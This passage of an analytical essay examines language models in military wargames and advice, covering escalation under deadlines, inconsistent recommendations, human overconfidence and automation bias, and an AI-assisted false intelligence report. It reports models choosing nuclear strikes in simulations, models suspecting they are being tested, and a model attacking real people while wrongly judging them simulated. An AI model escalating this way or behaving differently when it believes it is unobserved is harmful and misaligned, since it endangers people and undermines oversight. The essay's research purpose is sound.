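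An adversary also has every reason to deceive the forecaster, a problem that doesn't arise when forecasting petrol prices or aircraft deliveries. Developers can correct a miscalibrated system only if they have enough outcomes to learn from. Metaculus improved its bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016 by adjusting their probabilities using earlier results, but no comparable series of strikes exists.

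These limits apply to human advisers as well. No general has a long record of forecasting whether surprise attacks will succeed, and few have any scored forecasting record. The best AI systems, by contrast, have matched professionals on hundreds of public questions, which supports a model's forecasts on similar questions, such as whether a factory will deliver its missiles by spring. But a leader has as much reason to doubt a general's 85% estimate as a model's when the question is whether an attack would succeed or how the rival would respond. One practical advantage of the model is that staff can ask it the same question fifty times in different words and see how far the answer moves.

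## How language models behave in wargames when told that time is running out

A briefing about a window of opportunity nearly always includes a deadline. Staff who ask a language model about the window will probably mention how soon it may close and what their government wants to achieve. Wargame studies show how much such details can change a model's choices. In most of these studies the model plays a national leader, and in a few it advises one.

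In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight imaginary countries for 14 days, with a single model making all their decisions. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. They tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Most escalated within the two weeks, even when the game began without a conflict. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict, countries tended to build up their arsenals, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Some of the reasons the models gave were about the advantage of striking first. The researchers also cite older research in which heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use, perhaps because programs don't sufficiently account for the non-material harm of war.

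The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, made different choices when the scenario was framed differently, and took little account of differences between opponents. Neither experiment was designed to test the effect of a deadline.

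### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in wargames. The powers loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear weapons and the other has a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

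Each turn, the model first assesses the situation, its opponent and its own abilities. It then forecasts the opponent's next action and rates its confidence in that forecast as high, medium or low. Finally, it announces an intention and chooses an action, which may differ from what it announced. Both players choose at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice first.

The models choose from a list of 30 actions with descriptions. Payne gives each action a score that the models don't see: 0 for returning to pre-crisis positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The side that takes the more forceful action generally gains territory, and a side with a large enough lead wins. Nuclear moves carry a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that makes the action more extreme than the player intended,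 and only that player learns it was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side chose an action scored at 450 or higher. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but the actions scored 850 and 950 are threats, so fewer games may have included an actual nuclear attack. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender.

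After a player made any nuclear move, even a warning, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only 25% of 268 cases. A player that expected its rival to back down would usually have been wrong, as Trump was about Iran in 2026.

### What the deadlines changed

Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. Its median peak score was 175 without a deadline, which corresponds to moving nuclear weapons closer to the front, and 900 with one, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final nuclear warning. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one.

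Accidents explain a little of this. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, but only because accidents raised its choices of 950 and 725. If we count the values it chose instead, the median for the deadline games falls to about 790, still far above 175.

The deadline hardly changed how the other two models behaved. Claude's average action rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180, while GPT-5.2's rose from 78 to 200. Claude and Gemini were already aggressive without a deadline, which left less room for one to change their behavior. A buyer who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended scenarios would have thought it was the safest of the three.

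The two sets of games differed in their subjects as well as their deadlines. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while the games with deadlines were about scarce minerals, a feared nuclear attack, the survival of a regime and a military standoff. Some of the briefings for the games with deadlines came close to recommending nuclear weapons. Players read that success required "decisive nuclear action" in the first-strike scenario and that "all options must be considered" in the regime-survival scenario. Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario, but thinks timing explains the change because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

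The contest over minerals is probably the most useful comparison, since no one's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 still escalated as far as 450 and 725 in its two games there. Payne also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the game didn't stop at the deadline and GPT-5.2 de-escalated. Those rounds would be a better comparison, but the published list of games without deadlines doesn't include that scenario.

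A deadline can also be a good reason to escalate. On the last turn of a wargame over minerals that it was losing, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to a nuclear strike was "certain strategic defeat". Under the strike-or-wait rule, waiting was then as bad as failing, so any chance of success justified the strike. GPT-5.2 struck and won. Its reasoning was sound within the game, which ended before anyone could retaliate. A real government that lost a mining concession would still have a country to protect, and it could face retaliation if it launched a nuclear strike.

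GPT-5.2's change of behaviour is weak evidence of overconfidence, because Payne recorded what the models did but not their estimates of each action's chance of success. A deadline could have led GPT-5.2 to act at lower odds of success, raised its estimate of those odds, or both. Only a higher estimate would be the kind of error that makes leaders overconfident that an adversary is briefly vulnerable.

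### Windows that came from the briefing

In the power-transition games, a rising state faces a dominant power in decline. Payne finds that models in every one of these games reasoned that the opportunity might not come again and that they should act before the balance shifted. He describes such reasoning as spontaneous, but Claude wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Those words aren't in the scenarios Payne printed, so they may come from another part of the instructions. The rising power does read in the printed text that this is its moment.

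At most six of the nine open-ended games used the power-transition scenario, since at least three used the alliance scenario. These games suggest that a model will readily build an argument around a window of opportunity someone has told it about. They can't show whether it would see one in neutral evidence, because the shift in power was built into the scenario.

In the first-strike scenario, players were told that intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack. They were also told that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. The printed briefing is the same for both players, so each was warned of an imminent attack by an opponent that had received the same warning, though neither had chosen to attack at the start of the game.

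In one of these games Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by turn 4, the only time any model did so deliberately. Its explanation included the line "the window for preemptive action is closing", which repeats its briefing almost word for word. Gemini also had some evidence from the game itself, because GPT-5.2 had issued a final nuclear warning three turns in a row and was gradually escalating its nuclear attacks. But an officer who read the explanation might have mistaken the line about the window for an independent assessment rather than a repetition of the briefing.

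Claude treated the same warning with more suspicion. The crisis briefing expressed "high confidence" in the intelligence, but the general description of Claude's state rated confidence as "moderate with significant gaps." On the first turn of a game against Gemini, Claude cited the lower rating and noted that acting on a mistake could cause the war that the action was meant to prevent. It returned to pre-crisis positions, built up pressure later, and won.

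Both ratings describe analytic confidence, meaning the quality of the evidence behind an estimate rather than the probability of the event. This game shows that a model can use such a rating if the briefing's writer leaves it in, but one game is not enough to conclude that the rating reliably restrains models.

### Forecasts of the opponent's next move

Payne compared each forecast with what the opponent did. In the table, a positive bias means opponents were more aggressive on average than the model expected.

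| Model | Average error, in points | Bias, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |

GPT-5.2 overestimated opponents' restraint, Gemini underestimated it, and Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. Gemini's bias may help explain its aggression, since a player that overestimates the threat has more reason to strike first.

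The point scale makes some of these forecasts look better than they were. Limited sanctions score 20 and a ground advance with sustained bombardment scores 70, so a model that predicted sanctions and faced an invasion would count as within 50 points. The models also had different opponents to predict. GPT-5.2 often faced Claude, which usually went further than it had announced once it was making nuclear moves, while Claude often faced GPT-5.2, whose actions matched its announcements about 75% of the time.

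Some of the worst errors came just before a deadline. On the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude was close to winning a standoff against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude wrote "suggests their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won the game. Gemini made a similar mistake near the end of a regime-survival game. It predicted all-out conventional war, but GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into a full nuclear attack.

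Claude and Gemini both treated GPT-5.2's past restraint as evidence of weak resolve, but the approaching deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to lose. The historical attackers misjudged their opponents' resolve in much the same way.

Payne never compares the models' confidence ratings with the accuracy of their forecasts, so the study doesn't show whether their confidence was justified. He has published the results, so another researcher could check whether, among the roughly 650 forecasts, those marked "high" were right more often than those marked "low". They could also check whether "high" ratings became more common as a deadline approached. They couldn't calculate a Brier score, because "high" doesn't correspond to a stated probability.

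The models' written doubts didn't always affect their choices. In a game against itself, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but threatened to destroy enemy cities on the same turn. A model's recommendation may therefore not take into account the caveats in its answer.

### Assigned goals and training data

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected their models to escalate and were surprised when they didn't. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their game involved two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The models set their own aims and could describe any move instead of choosing from a list.

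At first the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red some new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game assigns rather than from the models. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't settle the question. Their game differs from Payne's in at least two ways. His players had to win, and they could choose only from a list of moves. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying the goals and the list separately.

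In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been published on how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on published text would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders think.

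This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data. The data alone also can't explain League and Dawson's result, unless it was chance, because Red's behaviour changed when its instructions did. Goals alone can't explain Payne's results, because his three models played under the same rules and behaved very differently from one another when there was no deadline. Most likely, training determines how readily a model escalates, and the assigned goal determines how often it has a reason to.

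If goals matter this much, ordinary staff work could produce the same effect. Users normally give a planning tool an objective, and a request for ways to "end the threat this year" supplies both a goal and a deadline. An officer would have to ask separately whether to act at all.

League and Dawson noticed another problem in a set of Napoleonic wargames. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever was happening in the game. The model seems to have been reproducing history. A model told that an enemy's army is weakened and time is running out might likewise give a famous case, such as Israel's victory in 1967, more weight than the facts in the prompt, an error that repeating the game wouldn't reveal.

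### When models recommend instead of play

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) asked models to recommend a course of action, which is closer to what an adviser does. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and at Scale AI, the company leading the Thunderforge project. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

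In the escalation scenarios, the model chooses one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in none. Without human answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether either rate is too high.

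Payne's 95% isn't directly comparable with these much lower figures because it counts games, and each game gives the players many chances to escalate. He lists 28 choices scored at 450 or higher that were followed by another turn. Even if both players had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices, or 11%. Nuclear moves of any kind, including warnings, made up at least 41% of choices in Payne's games. That is more than the 23% for GLM, but the difference doesn't prove that models are more careful as advisers, because all of Payne's scenarios were severe crises between nuclear rivals.

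The models often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers kept the wording identical in every run but shuffled the order of the options.

A model that gave its usual answer about 85% of the time would give the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of prompts, since 0.845⁵ is 0.43, so the observed agreement of 43% is less random than it sounds. If the model were that consistent on every prompt, at least four of the five runs would agree on about 83% of them. The actual figure was 67%, so the inconsistency must be concentrated in certain models and prompts. An officer who asks a question only once can't tell whether the model would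 answer it inconsistently.

Inconsistent answers also make it easier for users to get the answer they already want. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and can show it to a leader without mentioning the other runs. The same problem arises when someone picks the best of many plans, except that here the tool evaluates the same plan each time.

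A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The researchers also tested framing by adding two sentences to the scenarios. One described a threat to the state's survival and the other mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. With both sentences, nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and the other five models showed no significant change. This is better evidence about framing than Payne's comparison, because only these sentences changed. The effects are much smaller than the change he observed in GPT-5.2, although the added sentences contained no deadline.

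Changing the country the models advised made a bigger difference. On average, they recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But it makes it harder to use a model to predict an enemy's response, because the prediction may depend more on the country's reputation than on its situation.

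A fixed list of options also leaves out many things an adviser might propose, such as consulting an ally or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. Across all subjects, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

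### Reducing escalation with simple changes

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment to see whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They used Mistral-7B, a small model whose developer had done little to make it safe, and ran each version of the experiment ten times.

One change was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduced the average escalation score by 38%, and lowering it to nearly zero reduced the score by 48%. This may be because models rarely choose extreme actions, and a low temperature makes them do so even less often. Each nuclear action adds 60 points to the score, so avoiding a few of them has a large effect.

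The other changes each added fewer than 50 words to the prompt. A summary of research on escalation reduced the score by 8%. Asking the model to write privately about balancing its objectives against the risk of an unwanted response reduced it by 28%. Asking it to write about de-escalation reduced it by 57%, and the model took no nuclear actions. Having the model write about escalation before choosing an action evidently had much more effect than giving it information on the subject.

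Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the behaviour in these wargames is easy to change. But if a sentence about de-escalation can halve a model's escalation score, a sentence saying that time is running out might raise it, and the person writing the prompt may favour a strike. The study tested only one small model, so the effect could be quite different in a stronger one.

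A lower escalation score doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. A model that always advised waiting would score well, even when waiting was a mistake. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that the game doesn't measure whether countries achieved their other aims. Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers more repeatable without making them more accurate. If a model has a 60% chance of recommending a strike at the normal setting, it may recommend one nearly every time at a low setting, and the staff would no longer see how close the decision was.

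### From playing a leader to advising one

Rivera and colleagues distinguish a model that advises people from one that acts for itself. They consider advice safer, though they warn that people may come to follow it with little thought. A model playing a wargame has to choose an action every turn and usually tries to win, while an adviser can give a probability, describe several options or point out that the evidence is poor.

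The roles assigned to the models may also have influenced their behavior. Payne described one of his leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, and Gemini repeatedly cited its reputation for unpredictability to justify its moves. He had each model play both leaders and found that its general style persisted, so the role doesn't fully explain its behavior. Still, a model used as an adviser wouldn't normally be told to be dramatic.

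Framing effects and inconsistency between runs are more likely to appear when models give advice, because Jensen and colleagues found both in models that were making recommendations. The effect of deadlines is less certain, because none of these studies changed only the deadline and then asked a model how likely an attack was to succeed.

A language model can be useful in some wargames without being able to forecast accurately. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that AI's value lies in exploring many ways a crisis might unfold, and that policymakers are wrong to ask whether it can predict how a war will end. This exploration could help a staff find a response it had overlooked, such as the closure of a strait. But it would be misleading to report the share of simulated wars that ended well as a chance of success, because that share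 depends on the game's rules and the model's tendencies.

The models in these studies are also out of date. Newer versions have replaced the three that Payne tested, as he expected. These may be more cautious or more aggressive, and a model given a military system's instructions and documents could behave differently again. The findings are therefore more useful as a list of things to test than as a description of any system now in service.

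Testing has become harder because newer models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns more generally that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. A model that recognises a wargame might be more careful because it expects someone to judge its answers, or more reckless because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Rivera and colleagues didn't mention the simulation and told their models that actions would have real consequences, but a current model may be less likely to believe that because the countries were named after colours.

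A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people by tampering with software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In many cases it attacked even though, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. By the same logic, Gemini's decision to start a nuclear war shouldn't be dismissed just because it may have known it was playing a game. A model asked for advice in a real crisis could wrongly conclude that it was in an exercise.

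## How officers and officials respond to a machine's advice

Governments usually answer worries about military AI by promising that a person will make the final decision. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who hear this imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged in 1983 that a computerised warning of American missiles was false. An officer who reads a model's assessment of whether an adversary is briefly vulnerable has a harder job than Petrov did, because no radar will confirm or refute the assessment within minutes. Any overconfidence the officer already has can also affect his or her judgement.

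### How confident officials are without a machine

The largest public set of probability estimates by security officials comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, all attending one of four defence colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 estimates. One question was whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most questions were about present facts like this, so Friedman could score the estimates immediately, but some were forecasts.

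Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and they were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they were certain. In the earlier strike example, a leader needed an 80% chance of success, so an adviser's estimate of 90% would seem to justify an attack. If the real chance was 57%, the strike would be worth −33 on average, compared with −10 for waiting.

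The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.250 they could have got by answering 50% to every question. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did have useful knowledge, but they overstated their certainty so much that they lost the benefit of it. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. Using words instead of numbers didn't help much, since statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time.

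Officials also found it easier to believe a false statement than to reject one. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to two such questions should add up to 100%. Across 280 pairs of questions, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of them. Officials' estimates therefore depend on the question's wording, much as language models' answers do.

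A little training reduced the overconfidence. Friedman randomly assigned some officials to read about how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took about two minutes. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest, and 91% of the improvement came from being more cautious. The trained officials still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so how long the effect lasts is unknown.

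Officials presumably take more care over real decisions than over these quick survey answers. The evidence on finished intelligence work is more mixed. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident, and another of 99 American forecasts, which were too confident on some subjects and too cautious on others. But leaders don't always wait for careful analysis. Friedman gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when senior American officials relied on an intuition that their forces could easily stabilise the country afterwards.

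Overconfident people also seem more willing to attack. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had volunteers play the leaders of fictional countries in a dispute. The players generally overrated their chances of success, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more, so some other difference between the sexes may explain part of the link. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a later computer-modelling study, suggests that groups, organisations and states make such biases worse. Friedman is less sure, because some studies find that discussion reduces bias, especially in groups whose members hold different views.

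He advises officials to treat a 90% estimate as closer to 60%, whether it is their own or someone else's. That would be sensible for most of the people he surveyed. But if a forecasting system's 90% claims come true 90% of the time, an officer who cuts them to 60% loses accurate information. Officers need to know how far to trust each source, and experiments with AI advisers suggest that many people don't know this.

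### Trusting a machine too much or too little

In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to failures in the system's automatic tracking and identification, and to the crews' habit of leaving it on its automatic settings. The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it.

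Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out who relies on machines. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they played ten rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

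People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge are the most likely to trust AI too much.

The differences are modest, though, and the expert group was small, with only 25 participants answering both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, either. Participants got just 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

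In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To separate good reliance from bad, they analyzed only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
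| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted for age, sex, skill and views of AI) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

By either measure, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. The real gap may be larger, because wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right. If both groups started with the right answer as often as they did in the practice rounds, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon it about 11% of the time and the public about 35% of the time. These are rough estimates, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

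The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made little difference to the public, who changed their answers in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds respectively. Caution about an untested adviser is a good habit, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. In service, an officer would often have to rely on the tool's maker for such a description.

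The last row of the table doesn't show how many people distrusted the AI, because it seems to include those who had no reason to change their first answer since it was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

The researchers think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results but say they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task, and the adjustment for skill relies on only five practice rounds. They were also volunteers, 45% of those invited, and took the survey three years after the public did, a period in which chatbots became common. The estimate for the cadets rests on 20 mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that soldiers will simply obey a machine. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is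 more accurate than people, while the public leaned clearly the other way.

### Advice that an officer cannot easily check

Judging a window of vulnerability is more like the experiment's harder rounds, in which the researchers completely hid one of the three features that identify an aircraft, than the easier ones. An officer can compare a wing with a drawing but has no similar reference for how a rival's government will respond to an attack. Participants also learned after each practice round whether they had been right. Officers rarely get such feedback on window assessments, and they may work for a leader who wants a particular answer.

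A language model can also support its advice with several paragraphs of argument, while the advice in the aircraft experiments was a single identification. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

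The participants weren't intelligence officers, and the questions had known answers. An experienced analyst might be harder to impress, but would have much more trouble discovering that an answer about a rival's intentions was wrong. Staff who ask a model to "explain in more detail" why a rival will soon be less vulnerable may become more confident in that claim without learning anything new.

People may also stop checking a machine's advice. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton business school research in which people using language models spent less and less time examining the results. Some relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, a behaviour the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

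A machine's good record can increase over-reliance on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a tool is right 49 times out of 50, checking its answers is almost always wasted effort. An officer who has seen it earn that record on questions about depots and radar sites may have lost the habit of checking by the time someone asks it whether a strike would succeed.

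### How caveats disappear on the way to the leader

Leaders seldom read a model's answer themselves. For example, an analyst might summarise the answer and someone else might turn the summary into a slide, both without lying, and the leader would then react to the slide.

| Stage | Wording | What has been lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | "There is about a 65% chance that the air defences are short of missiles. Most reports come from one informant. Without him, the chance is about 30%." | |
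| Analyst's summary | "The air defences are likely to be short of missiles, though reporting is limited." | Both probabilities and the reliance on one informant |
| Briefing slide | "Air defences short of missiles until spring" | All remaining doubt |
| Leader's question | "Can we be ready before spring?" | The possibility that there is no shortage |

The words "until spring" came from a separate report about when a factory would deliver new missiles. Whoever made the slide combined two uncertain claims into one statement of fact. By the end, the leader is asking about timing, and an adviser who wants to return to the informant has to interrupt the discussion.

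In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. President Kennedy thought it meant better odds than that and approved the invasion, which failed within three days.

The best-known example of a misleading slide comes from a NASA briefing. In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and engineers briefed managers on whether the damage was dangerous. A key slide had a reassuring title, but text near the bottom gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the pieces used in tests. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven, and the official investigation criticised NASA's use of slides in place of technical papers.

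Editors can also remove doubts when they prepare a report for a wider audience. In October 2002 the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons that left out many of the caveats in the secret estimate it was based on. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that this had misrepresented the analysts' judgements to the public. Finally, leaders can overlook the doubts in the advice they receive, as when Trump seemed to take only the good news from General Caine's advice on Iran.

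An organisation can also miss a warning that is already in its files. On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that outdated data was the likely cause and that the Maven targeting system's role is still in question. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military had missed a note identifying the target as a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

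These cases show that caveats get lost, but not how often, and most of them did not involve AI. An armed force could measure the problem by giving several staffs the same hedged estimate, having each prepare a briefing, and asking the people they brief what probability they took from the briefing.

AI could make the losses more common because it makes polished writing easy. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming centre at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to brief the uncertainty in their sources. She said AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and much harder to see where the data came from.

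### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly said the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had written the report with the help of AI. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

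Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, received from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the report look like any other.

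CNN spoke to four people who knew about the incident. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. One of the four called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

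CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), didn't say where it was going. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial or government chatbot. The published accounts don't cover what the analyst asked, whether the chatbot's answer indicated any uncertainty, or whether anyone compared the answer with the manifest before the report went out.

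The accounts also differ on who found the error. The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst, while Ynet and Schuler credit officials and mention an analyst only as the person who used the chatbot. The Pentagon didn't answer CNN's questions. Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate this incident and the Minab strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish either failure.

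"Almost started a war" is one anonymous person's opinion, and a similar mistake in 1993 ended peacefully. American intelligence agencies believed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. US warships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found none. The analysts made the same kind of error as the chatbot, but the two governments had weeks to resolve it. In 2026, aircraft were in the air before anyone rechecked the intelligence, and the boarding party apparently did not plan to ask for China's consent.

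The 2026 report contained a factual error, but it didn't claim that China was weak, that its weakness would end or that an attack on it would succeed. The incident is still relevant because it shows how an AI error can pass through an organisation and lead it to move forces. The people preparing the operation apparently didn't know at first that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so they lacked one of the best reasons to check the identification.

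A false report that a rival was briefly vulnerable would probably have been harder to catch. Someone can check whether a ship has nuclear components on board by rereading the manifest or inspecting the hold. Officials who took a second look at a forecast that a rival will recover by spring might find nothing they could prove wrong. They could trace its sources and question its assumptions, but that takes longer, and officials who think the opportunity is about to pass have a reason to skip those checks.

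### AI as a check on groupthink

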